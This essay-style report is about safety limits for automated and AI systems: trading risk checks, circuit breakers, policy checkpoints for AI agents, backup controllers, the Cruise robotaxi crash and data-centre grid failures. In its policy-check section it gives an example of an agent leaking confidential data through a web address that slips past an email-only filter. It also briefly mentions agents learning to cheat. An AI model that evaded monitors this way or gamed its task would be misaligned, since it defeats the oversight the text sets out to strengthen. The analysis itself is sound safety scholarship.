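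For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Nobody outside a company can tell whether the others broke the law, so the study does not conclude that they did. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, and each employer judges this for itself. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

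The published audits looked suspiciously good. They reported 386 impact ratios, each of which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Only nine were below 0.8, the level at which American regulators usually start to suspect discrimination. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Employers have good reason to withhold a poor result, because it could become evidence in a discrimination case that would cost far more than the fine. The threshold is also fairly lenient. The lending model described earlier approved 60% of one group and 50% of another, and its ratio of 0.83 is still above the threshold.

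Official enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. It also reports that when the staff called the city's hotline with test questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department had received very few complaints and had not checked whether its system for receiving them worked.

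This is strong evidence against one kind of audit law, in which the company decides whether it needs an audit, suffers if it publishes a bad one and rarely hears from an inspector. Current proposals for outside auditors of AI companies could repeat those mistakes or avoid them. The same city department has since shown that enforcement after harm can be effective. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a $131.5 million settlement in September 2026 with the delivery company DoorDash over alleged violations of the city's delivery worker laws. It included $115 million for more than 260,000 workers, or roughly $440 each, which few of them would have sued for alone. DoorDash must also set up a monitoring system that lets the department detect new violations. The department now plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450 and has created a team of 36 data scientists, technologists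 and economists, so its record on hiring tools may improve.

### How air crashes become design rules

Aviation has made much better use of review after harm. Under international rules, air accident investigators work to prevent further accidents and do not assign blame. In the United States, federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Airlines and manufacturers therefore have less reason to fear the findings than New York's employers had to fear a published audit.

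The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002 shows how a finding becomes a rule. A passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other, both carrying an automatic collision-avoidance system that did not use AI. The system instructed the passenger crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend, but an air traffic controller told the passenger crew to descend, and they followed the controller. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. German investigators found that the international rules on whom to obey were incomplete and contradictory. Pilots must now follow the automatic system, and engineers changed its software so that it could more reliably reverse an instruction when one aircraft does the opposite. European law made the new version compulsory.

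No committee had foreseen that exact combination of events, which is the best argument for learning from accidents. The lesson could have been learned 17 months earlier, when two Japanese airliners nearly collided after a similar conflict of instructions, but the rules did not change in time. The European deadline for refitting existing aircraft was December 2015, more than 13 years after the crash.

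Some of aviation's advantages would be hard to reproduce for AI. Thousands of aircraft share a design and stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash applies to many later flights. A company may replace an AI model several times before a two-year investigation ends. Investigators also depend on flight recorders, which airliners carry because the law requires them to.

### The case for waiting

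Defenders of ex post regulation can accept most of this and still argue for waiting, because regulators do not yet know what to require. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A regulator writing rules for AI in early 2023 would probably have focused on chatbots and said little about agents that pay suppliers or learn to cheat from a shared file.

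Tran similarly argues that some harms emerge only when people use a system in the real world, so even a detailed list of risks will miss them, and that nobody can put reliable probabilities on the rest. Tran does not want to abandon prevention, but thinks researchers and governments have neglected what should happen after harm, including who pays and how victims obtain compensation. Making it easier for victims to prove their case would also strengthen the incentives in Shavell's model.

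This case is persuasive against detailed rules about how to build an AI system, but weaker against limits that work whatever the cause of the fault. A rule could have required Knight Capital's router to stop at a loss limit without anyone foreseeing the forgotten code. The other half of Collingridge's dilemma also counts against waiting, since companies will have built their operations around AI agents by the time the evidence is complete. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites a similar point from the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, that an AI system being hard to control once it exists does not make its development harder to regulate beforehand. Collingridge himself advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can easily correct if they prove wrong. For AI-run infrastructure, that supports early rules on keeping records and being able to replace faulty components, and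 caution about rules that prescribe a particular design.

The other serious objection is that rules could keep new companies out of the market. A $0.6 million precaution takes 0.06% of annual revenue at a company with revenue of $1 billion and 12% at one with revenue of $5 million. If rules keep small companies out, customers have fewer providers to choose from and a fault at one provider affects more people, so the rules could increase the damage from failures.

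The usual reply is that liability also deters small companies least, because they have the least to lose. A start-up with $5 million in assets can lose no more than that, so halving the 2% risk of a $100 million accident saves it only $50,000. Exempting small companies would therefore remove the rule where nothing else replaces it. Compulsory insurance would be more flexible if insurers could tell careful companies from careless ones and charge them accordingly, but a new company with no safety record may find the premium as hard to afford as the precaution. It seems better to base the duty on the harm a system could do. A start-up whose agent orders stationery could then operate without the cut-off, while one whose agent runs a city's water pumps would need it from the first day.

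## Automatic limits on what a system may do

A cut-off on a city's water pumps and a spending ceiling on a purchasing agent are both automatic limits. Most work through a pre-action check, which approves, blocks or alters an action before it takes effect. Financial trading is the most mature example, because a faulty trading program can lose millions of dollars in seconds and regulators have specified in detail what the checks must cover. The market failures described here involved ordinary automation and human traders, not AI.

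### One order through a pre-action check

Suppose a trading program proposes to buy 2,000 shares at $20.10 when the market price is $20. The broker already has $1.99 million in open positions and pending orders. Before the order can reach an exchange, a separate program compares it with limits that the broker set in advance:

| Limit | Setting | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Within 5% of the market price | 0.5% above | Pass |
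| Size | At most $100,000 per order | $40,200 | Pass |
| Rate | At most 50 orders a second | 12th order this second | Pass |
| Exposure | At most $2 million in total | Raises the total to about $2.03 million | Fail |

The check can block the order, cut it to the roughly $10,000 that still fits under the limit, or hold it for a person to decide. In each case, it records the order, the limits in force at that moment, the result and the name of anyone who released it.

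The size limit catches an order mistyped with an extra zero, the rate limit catches a program stuck in a loop, and the exposure limit catches a long series of orders that each look normal. Exposure is the hardest to check because it depends on all the other orders the broker has sent. If the check counted only completed trades, a program could send a hundred orders before the first one completed, and the check would compare them all with the same out-of-date total.

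An automatic limit works only on actions that pass through it. Until the rules changed, some American brokers let customers trade under the broker's identity without sending their orders through the broker's systems. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes this "naked" access, which customers liked partly because it was faster. The broker was legally responsible for the trades but might not know about them, and some brokers simply relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls. The SEC calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

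The check should also run outside the program it limits. A fault in a trading program can disable a limit written into the same code, and an engineer who updates the program may remove the limit without realising it. A separate check can fail too, but one mistake is less likely to break both the program and the check.

### What American and European trading rules require

The SEC responded to naked access with Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule. Under the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), a broker must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold, that falls outside reasonable price or size limits, or that looks like a duplicate. These financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's own checks are not enough. The broker may delegate certain other checks to a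 customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end client better, but remains responsible for them. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

The rule sets no numerical limits and lets each broker choose "appropriate" thresholds, which makes sense if brokers know their own business better than the SEC does. This discretion also makes it possible for a broker to have a limit that doesn't stop orders, as happened at Knight Capital, which had not linked its risk monitor to order entry.

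The European Union's equivalent, RTS 6, is a more specific set of technical standards under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the relevant chapter in the version retained by the UK, requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. Firms must count every order towards these limits as soon as they send it, so the totals stay up to date. They must also cap the number of times a trading strategy can repeat itself. Once a strategy reaches the cap, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This can stop a runaway loop even before anyone knows what caused it.

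RTS 6 also requires "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange where it trades. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, so it can cancel one program's orders and keep the rest. A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades, and a fast program may have completed most of its orders before someone uses it. Firms must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, which may require another way to manage the positions it leaves.

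While the firm is trading, both the trader in charge of an algorithm and independent risk staff must monitor it, and their systems must produce an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. In the SEC's example, the faulty program would have sent 5,000 orders worth $30 million before the alert appeared, and someone would still have to read it and decide what to do. Alerts can therefore help with problems that the automatic limits miss, but they cannot replace the limits.

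These rules have not made firms' controls uniform. A flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022 led European regulators to review firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. The EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2026), reported the result on 26 February 2026 in a non-binding briefing for national supervisors. It found that most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". The briefing does not give the number of firms that fell short, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem is.

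Much of ESMA's guidance concerns who can override a limit. Hard blocks are compulsory, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks as well. A soft block warns a trader that an order is approaching a limit, and the trader may override it. A hard block must stop the order, and ESMA does not count a block as hard if the trading desk can override it, whether a trader acts alone or with a colleague's agreement. RTS 6 allows a firm to send a blocked order only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

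ESMA also warns about split orders. Trading programs often divide a large order into many small ones, each of which may pass the size limit even though the total does not. Firms should therefore check the original order, each part and the running total of the parts. Checking the running total would also catch the purchasing agent's string of €40,000 orders.

ESMA advises firms to write hard limits into the trading algorithm itself where possible. This stops traders from changing the limits, but it gives little protection against a fault in the algorithm. ESMA is stricter about brokers that give clients direct access to a market. These brokers must run their own checks, separate from any that the client uses. Every firm would be safer with a separate check as well, even if its algorithms already contain limits.

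The briefing mostly applies existing rules to AI. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI specifically, and the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. ESMA notes that some firms use AI to generate trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human intervention. When firms set their limits, it expects them to consider the full range of signals the AI might produce. They should also treat retraining a model as a change that may require new tests, and watch for small adjustments that add up to a large, untested change.

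A price or size limit works the same way whether an order came from a neural network or a spreadsheet, so trading firms do not need a new kind of check for AI. Choosing the limits is difficult because firms usually base them on how an algorithm has behaved in the past, and a retrained model may behave differently. ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which may be much harder than limiting the resulting orders.

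### Pausing a whole market

A broker's check covers only that broker's orders, and thousands of orders can each pass their checks and still cause a crash together. Exchanges therefore use circuit breakers, automatic rules that pause trading when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. US stock exchanges adopted market-wide breakers in 1988, after the 1987 crash. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the current version. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Only the 20% halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards, shortly before the market closes.

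In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and then recovered. During the crash, a mutual fund company was using an algorithm to sell E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. According to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, the algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This was a kind of rate limit, but it rose with trading volume, so heavy trading by others allowed the algorithm to sell faster. It sold about 35,000 contracts in less than 14 minutes, or roughly 2,500 a minute. In an earlier sale that also took price and time into account, the company took five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, or 250 a minute.

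Two weeks after the crash, Terrence Duffy, chairman of the futures exchange's parent company, CME Group, explained the pause to a US Senate subcommittee (Duffy, 2010, *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*). He said the immediate danger came from stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. One stop order for 150 contracts pushed the index future from 1,062 points to 1,060.25. That triggered more stop orders, which took the price to 1,059, where another order for 150 contracts pushed it to 1,056. More would have followed, but the exchange's software was designed to pause trading if stop orders were about to move the price by more than six points, or about half a percent.

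Trading stopped at 2:45:28 p.m. Eastern time for five seconds, during which traders could still enter and cancel most kinds of order. It resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had reached 1,097. Duffy credited the pause for the recovery, though he headed the company that designed it. The US regulators' staff report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), supports at least the sequence of events. Selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the five seconds, and prices stabilised afterwards.

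The stock market had no equivalent pause, so individual shares offer a rough comparison. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares under its own rules, but other exchanges did not have to follow. Duffy believed that sell orders moved to exchanges with fewer buyers. More than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent. Orders could bypass the New York exchange's safeguard, just as they could bypass a broker's check under naked access.

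The link between trading halts in shares and futures has not been entirely automatic either. US shares hit the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each time, CME staff learned of the share halt on a conference call and halted futures trading by hand, roughly a minute after the shares had stopped. About 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

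China's experience suggested that a circuit breaker could make a crash worse. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index halted the Chinese market for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit the first threshold at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so traders had about a minute after the pause before the market closed for the day. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening and, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from the Bank of Finland, admitted that the mechanism had amplified volatility.

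The usual explanation is the "magnet effect". Traders who fear that a halt will trap them sell earlier, and their selling pushes the price towards the threshold. If this is right, the breaker helps cause the price fall it is supposed to contain.

The evidence is mixed, even for the same four days in China. Jian, Zhu and colleagues examined second-by-second futures data in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. They found that as the index approached a threshold, ordinary volatility and the chance of a further price fall stayed about the same, but sudden price jumps became more likely. Demand to trade immediately also rose, while the supply of willing counterparties did not. Jumps were not linked to distance from the threshold in a comparison period when the index moved similarly but no breaker was in force. This is fairly good evidence that the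 breaker had some effect, although it rests on very few trading days.

By contrast, *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior* found no magnet effect between China's 5% and 7% thresholds, although the speed of the second fall seems to suggest one there. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which volatility rises sharply as a halt approaches, and their data support the model.

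The American trading halts of March 2020 suggest the opposite. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade group, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts and that selling pressure eased once trading resumed. The MWCB Working Group, made up of exchanges and other industry representatives, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Both groups have an interest in that conclusion. More importantly, the halts are a weak test, because three of the four came within six minutes of the market opening, one of them after a single second, so traders had little time to see the threshold coming. In addition, no one can observe how prices would have moved on those mornings without a halt.

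A magnet effect seems possible but not inevitable, and the design of the breaker probably matters. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and the second stopped trading until the next day. The first two American thresholds are six points apart, and neither halt lasts longer than 15 minutes. A trader has less reason to rush if the halt will be short and the next threshold is far away. Other automatic limits are likely to create a similar problem wherever people or programs can see a limit approaching and gain by acting before it applies.

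### Policy checks for AI agents

An AI agent acts by calling tools, such as a payment service or a database. The language model produces a structured request that names the tool and supplies the details, and ordinary software carries it out. Between these two steps, a policy check follows almost the same steps as the check on a share order. If the purchasing agent requests a payment of €60,000, the policy check looks up whether the agent may use the payment tool, whether the supplier is on the approved list and whether the amount is within the limits for one order and for the day. It then allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a manager, and records the outcome.

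*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for checking an agent's requests instead of trying to predict its behaviour. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a particular property, such as obeying a company's policy. Checking whether a request is on a list of permitted requests is much easier. McCann therefore proposes that an agent's code should be able to compute and make requests, but have no means of acting by itself. A single checkpoint would carry out every permitted action, and the agent would hold no password or key that let it bypass the checkpoint.

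McCann illustrates the danger with an agent that can send emails, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks the agent's emails for confidential information but does not cover its browser, so the agent can still leak the information by opening a web address that contains it. A single checkpoint would at least process the browser request too.

The checkpoint applies a rule to every action, but someone still has to find a rule that separates good actions from bad ones. If the policy allows browsing, a web address that contains stolen data may look like any other. The company could restrict the agent to a short list of trusted websites, but that would make it less useful for research. Or it could have another AI model judge each address, which brings back the uncertainty that McCann wants to avoid.

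This difference affects how often a check is wrong. Comparing a payment with €50,000 is exact as long as the amount in the request is correct, but a judgment about whether a message contains confidential information can be wrong. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 requests a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a check blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It will block 9 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its blocks will be mistakes. Staff who review the blocked requests may soon get used to approving them.

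For most agents, the delay from automatic checks matters less than the time people spend on review. Besanson assumed a delay of 21 milliseconds per step, which adds about one second to a 50-step task. About 160 of every 1,000 orders needed review, and at five minutes each, those reviews would take a manager more than 13 hours. A trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second, however, leaves only one millisecond for each if the check handles them one at a time. That is enough time for a few comparisons but not for another AI model to review the order.

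Even a perfect check enforces only the policy it is given. McCann, who offers the strongest guarantees, says that such a system will carry out a bad policy exactly as written. If the approved list includes a fraudulent supplier, the check will let the agent pay it, and the record will show full compliance. If a manager enters the daily limit as €5,000,000 instead of €500,000, the check will enforce the wrong figure.

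A policy can also block too much. A hospital's purchasing agent might need to order €80,000 of replacement ventilator parts at two in the morning. If no manager answered in time, Besanson's design would refuse the order. Refusing is the cautious choice when an office is short of stationery, but for the hospital it could be more dangerous than approving the order.

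## Fail-safe states and backup controllers

Designers have to choose a fail-safe system's safe state in advance. Refusing to act is not always the right choice, as the hospital's order for ventilator parts shows.

A fail-safe detects a fault, selects a safe state, reaches it and stays there until someone clears the fault. A lift can do this without a computer. If the car descends too fast, a spinning device called a governor detects the excess speed and makes a set of jaws grip the guide rails. The jaws bring the car to its safe state, a standstill, and hold it there until a mechanic releases them. The lift's ordinary brake needs electric current to stay open, so a power cut applies it.

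### Stopping or carrying on

A lift can stop almost anywhere because its passengers can wait for help, but an airliner has to stay in the air, so engineers make it fail-operational, which means it can keep a reduced service running after a fault. A twin-engine airliner can keep flying on one engine. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners carry several flight-control computers, and if too many computers or sensors fail, the remaining computers use simpler rules that drop some automatic protections but still let the pilots steer. The spare equipment is expensive, has to work immediately, and only keeps the aircraft flying until it can land.

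A power grid needs both approaches, because a faulty line must be disconnected while the rest of the network keeps running. When a tree touches a line, protective relays disconnect that line within a fraction of a second. This fail-safe response is safe only as long as the other lines stay connected. Restarting a whole grid can take days, so operators make sure the grid can lose any one large line or power station without a blackout.

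Some AI systems can safely stop when they fail. If a program that recommends films fails, the website can show everyone the same list. But if a program that balances a power grid or steers a car at 70 miles an hour fails, something else has to take over.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design called Simplex for systems whose main software is too complicated to verify. Engineers now use the broader name runtime assurance. The design has four parts:

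1. A complex controller, which could be a neural network, runs the system in normal conditions. Nobody has to prove that it is always right.
2. A backup controller does the job less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify. They work out the recoverable set, meaning all the conditions from which the backup can still keep the system safe.
3. A monitor checks, many times a second, whether the system could leave the recoverable set before the next check.
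4. If it could, a switch gives control to the backup.

The monitor must switch while recovery is still possible, which is before anything looks dangerous. For example, a warehouse robot at its top speed of 4 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, needs v²/2a, or 4 metres, to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the robot can travel another 1.2 metres before it starts to slow. The monitor must therefore switch when an obstacle is 5.2 metres away. If it waited until 4 metres, the robot could hit the obstacle at about 2.2 metres per second.

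This is the earlier timing condition expressed as a distance, and it depends on estimating the braking force correctly. On a wet floor that halves that force, the robot needs 9.2 metres to stop, so a monitor still set to 5.2 metres will act too late. Designers can set the distance for the worst floor they expect, but then the robot will often stop for obstacles that its main controller would have steered around.

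The system also needs a rule for returning control to the main controller. If the main controller took over again as soon as the robot was 5.3 metres from the obstacle, control might keep switching between the two controllers. Designers can require a larger margin or a person's approval before the main controller resumes.

The same design would help the hospital. Its backup could be a short program that orders a fixed quantity of critical parts from the usual supplier. If delivery takes three days, the monitor would have to switch to the backup while the hospital still had more than three days' stock, whether or not a manager had answered the agent. But many AI systems do work that no simple program can do, even badly. Nobody has a short, verified program that can drive through city traffic, so a driverless car's backup usually does little more than stop the car.

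### Fighter aircraft that avoid the ground

The best-known example in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014. It contains no AI, and the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The backup can perform only one manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at about five times the force of gravity.

The system continually predicts the path that this manoeuvre would follow and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path is about to come too close to the ground, the system takes over, and it returns control once the aircraft is clear. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. The system therefore steps in later than a pilot would normally pull up. If it stepped in earlier, pilots who fly low on purpose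 might switch it off.

In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the F-16 went into a steep dive. The instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The student was still unconscious when the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled the aircraft up. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. The events are few, but the evidence for each can be unusually clear, since an unconscious pilot would have had almost no chance of surviving without the system.

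The design suits this problem very well because the ground does not move, engineers have mapped it, and climbing away from it is nearly always safe. The map does not include other aircraft, so the system cannot prevent a mid-air collision. A driverless car is a harder problem because much of what surrounds it moves and no single manoeuvre is nearly always right.

### How often a backup may fail

A backup that rarely operates can break without anyone noticing. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sets limits on this risk through four safety integrity levels. One scale is for functions needed no more than once a year, and the other is for functions in frequent or continuous use:

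| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Suppose the automatic cut-off on a city's water pumps has one channel, meaning one complete chain from sensor to switch. It suffers 0.02 dangerous undetected failures a year, and engineers test it once a year. Just after a test, the chance that it is broken is close to zero. Just before the next one, it is about 2%. The average over the year is

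λT/2 = 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01

where λ is the yearly failure rate and T the time between tests in years. The cut-off would fail about once in every 100 times that the city needed it, which puts it on the border between levels 1 and 2.

The city could add a second channel, so that either one can stop the pumps. If the two fail independently, the average chance that both are broken is (λT)²/3, or about 0.00013, which meets level 3. This is slightly higher than 0.01 × 0.01 because both channels are most likely to be broken at the same time, just before the yearly test.

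Real channels are seldom fully independent. A flood could disable both, or one technician could set both to the wrong pressure. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, the calculation becomes

0.1 × 0.02/2 + (0.9 × 0.02)²/3 = 0.001 + 0.00011 ≈ 0.0011

The pair is now about eight times as likely to fail as the independent pair, and it drops to level 2. Almost all the remaining risk comes from shared causes. A third channel exposed to the same causes would reduce the total risk only to about 0.0010. Testing the two channels every six months would reduce it to about 0.0005 and would probably cost less.

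Shared causes of failure are a greater problem for software. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and will fail on the same input, so a second copy protects against broken hardware but not against a bug. Having different people write each version helps less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of one program, written separately by students at two universities. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. AI models from different companies probably share mistakes too, since the companies train them on much of the same text.

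IEC 61508 treats software bugs as design errors rather than assigning software a random failure rate, and it specifies which development methods to use at each safety integrity level. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at level 2 or above, which is another reason to keep the backup controller simple and use AI only in the main controller.

### False trips and voting

A channel can also fail by stopping the pumps when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a false trip. A false trip cuts off the water, and operators who experience enough of them may disable the protection.

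Adding a second channel makes false trips more common, because either channel can cause one. Requiring both to agree prevents most false trips, but then one broken channel is enough to block a real one. The usual compromise is to install three channels and act when any two agree. The following figures assume that each channel also produces one false trip every ten years, that engineers repair it within a day, and that a tenth of both kinds of failure have a shared cause:

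| Arrangement | Chance of failing when needed | False trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Two channels, either can act | 0.0011 | 0.19 |
| Two channels, both must agree | 0.019 | 0.01 |
| Three channels, two must agree | 0.0013 | 0.01 |

Two-out-of-three voting is almost as safe as the safest arrangement and causes about one-nineteenth as many false trips. Engineers can also test one channel while the other two stay in service. Voting cannot correct an error that all three channels share, and shared causes again account for most of the remaining failures.

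### A robotaxi that moved after stopping

These calculations cover equipment that breaks, but not equipment that works as designed and moves to the wrong state. The latter happened in a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The car was a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and AI was part of its driving system. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

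A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian at about 22 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked too late, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. At 1.83 seconds it started moving again to pull over, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for as much as 100 feet, but it stopped because it detected a spinning wheel. It never recognised that someone was underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

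The industry calls the car's goal a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition, not necessarily the lowest possible risk. Pulling over after a minor collision is often sensible, because another vehicle could hit a car left in a traffic lane, but the right choice depends on what the car has just hit. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering firm Exponent found that the car failed to detect the pedestrian's location and misjudged its own position and which part of it had hit her. The car classified the crash as a side impact. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so more reliable components would not have helped.

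Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, and they had seen the woman on its bonnet in a short video. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their permission before moving again. This rule would have worked even though the car misinterpreted the crash, because the car only has to detect that it may have hit a person and then stay stopped until someone clears the fault, which is the last step of an ordinary fail-safe.

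Exponent accepted in its report that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would have investigated before driving on. Some Cruise staff, however, called tracking a pedestrian through a crash like this an "insane hypothetical". A car that always stays put also creates risks, since it may block a fire engine, as stalled robotaxis in San Francisco have done.

On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledges that one reason the state gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging. Two weeks later Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the US road safety agency's investigation, includes Cruise's statement that the car would have remained stationary with the new version. Review after the harm produced a specific correction in five weeks, partly because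 Cruise could change the whole fleet's software at once.

### Data centres that left the grid together

A state that is safe for one system can also be unsafe when many systems enter it at once. When the grid voltage drops, a data centre protects its computers by switching to batteries and then, if necessary, to its own generators. On 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia with a combined demand of about 1,500 MW did this almost simultaneously. Conventional protection equipment triggered the switch to backup power, regardless of what the computers were running.

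NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, traces the event in its *Incident Review* to a failed lightning arrester on a 230-kilovolt line. The line's controls disconnected it, then tried several times to reconnect it, which is normal because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so the attempts caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, and the grid's own protection worked correctly every time.

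Many of the data centres had equipment that counted dips and, typically, switched the site to backup power after three within a minute. The site then stayed on backup until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. A commentary in POWER Magazine attributes this to two uncoordinated protection schemes, one on the line and one inside the data centres. That seems a better explanation than oversensitive computers. The counting rule was reasonable for one building, but similar settings in many buildings became a common cause of disconnection. A law that gives everyone the same threshold carries the same risk.

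A sudden loss of demand raises both voltage and frequency, but operators had prepared mainly for the opposite problem, the loss of a large power station. The effects were mild this time. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and voltage reached 7% above nominal before operators lowered it by switching off voltage-support equipment.

A larger loss followed two years later, on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, a line failed and 2,970 MW of data centres switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to leave the grid. Total demand in PJM's region fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. PJM reduced generation and was back within its limits in nine minutes, without serious harm to the grid. The second wave is more worrying, because the first group's switch to its safe state created a fault for the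 second group.

### Rules for staying connected

The remedy is a ride-through requirement, which obliges sites to stay connected during brief disturbances. Texas had approved one less than two weeks before the 2026 event. *Large Computational Load Ride-Through Requirements* (2026), from ERCOT, the operator of the state's main grid, took effect on 1 August. It requires large computing sites to stay connected for at least 0.15 seconds when voltage falls below 35% of normal, and for longer when the dip is shallower. Sites may draw less power during a deep dip but must return to 90% of their earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Batteries can supply the computers during the dip, so a site can protect its equipment without leaving the grid for hours.

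The rule also forbids sites from disconnecting just because they have counted a certain number of dips that they should have ridden through. If a site's equipment has to count dips, the site must be able to withstand at least six in 90 seconds.

The Texas rule would have covered the 2024 event in Virginia, which had six dips in 82 seconds, the longest lasting 0.066 seconds. But it could still have allowed the counting equipment to disconnect a site after a seventh dip.

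Opponents doubted that suitable technology was available, and some large customers argued that ERCOT had no authority over them. The rule exempts most sites that, by 14 November 2025, were operating or had signed the necessary agreements and met certain other conditions. ERCOT may still ask exempt sites to use less power at times, according to its *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026). A covered site that fails to ride through a disturbance has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to submit a plan and 180 to carry it out. If the danger is imminent, ERCOT can order the site off the grid until it can comply. Grid operators can prepare for a disconnection they order themselves, but they could not prepare for what happened in Virginia.

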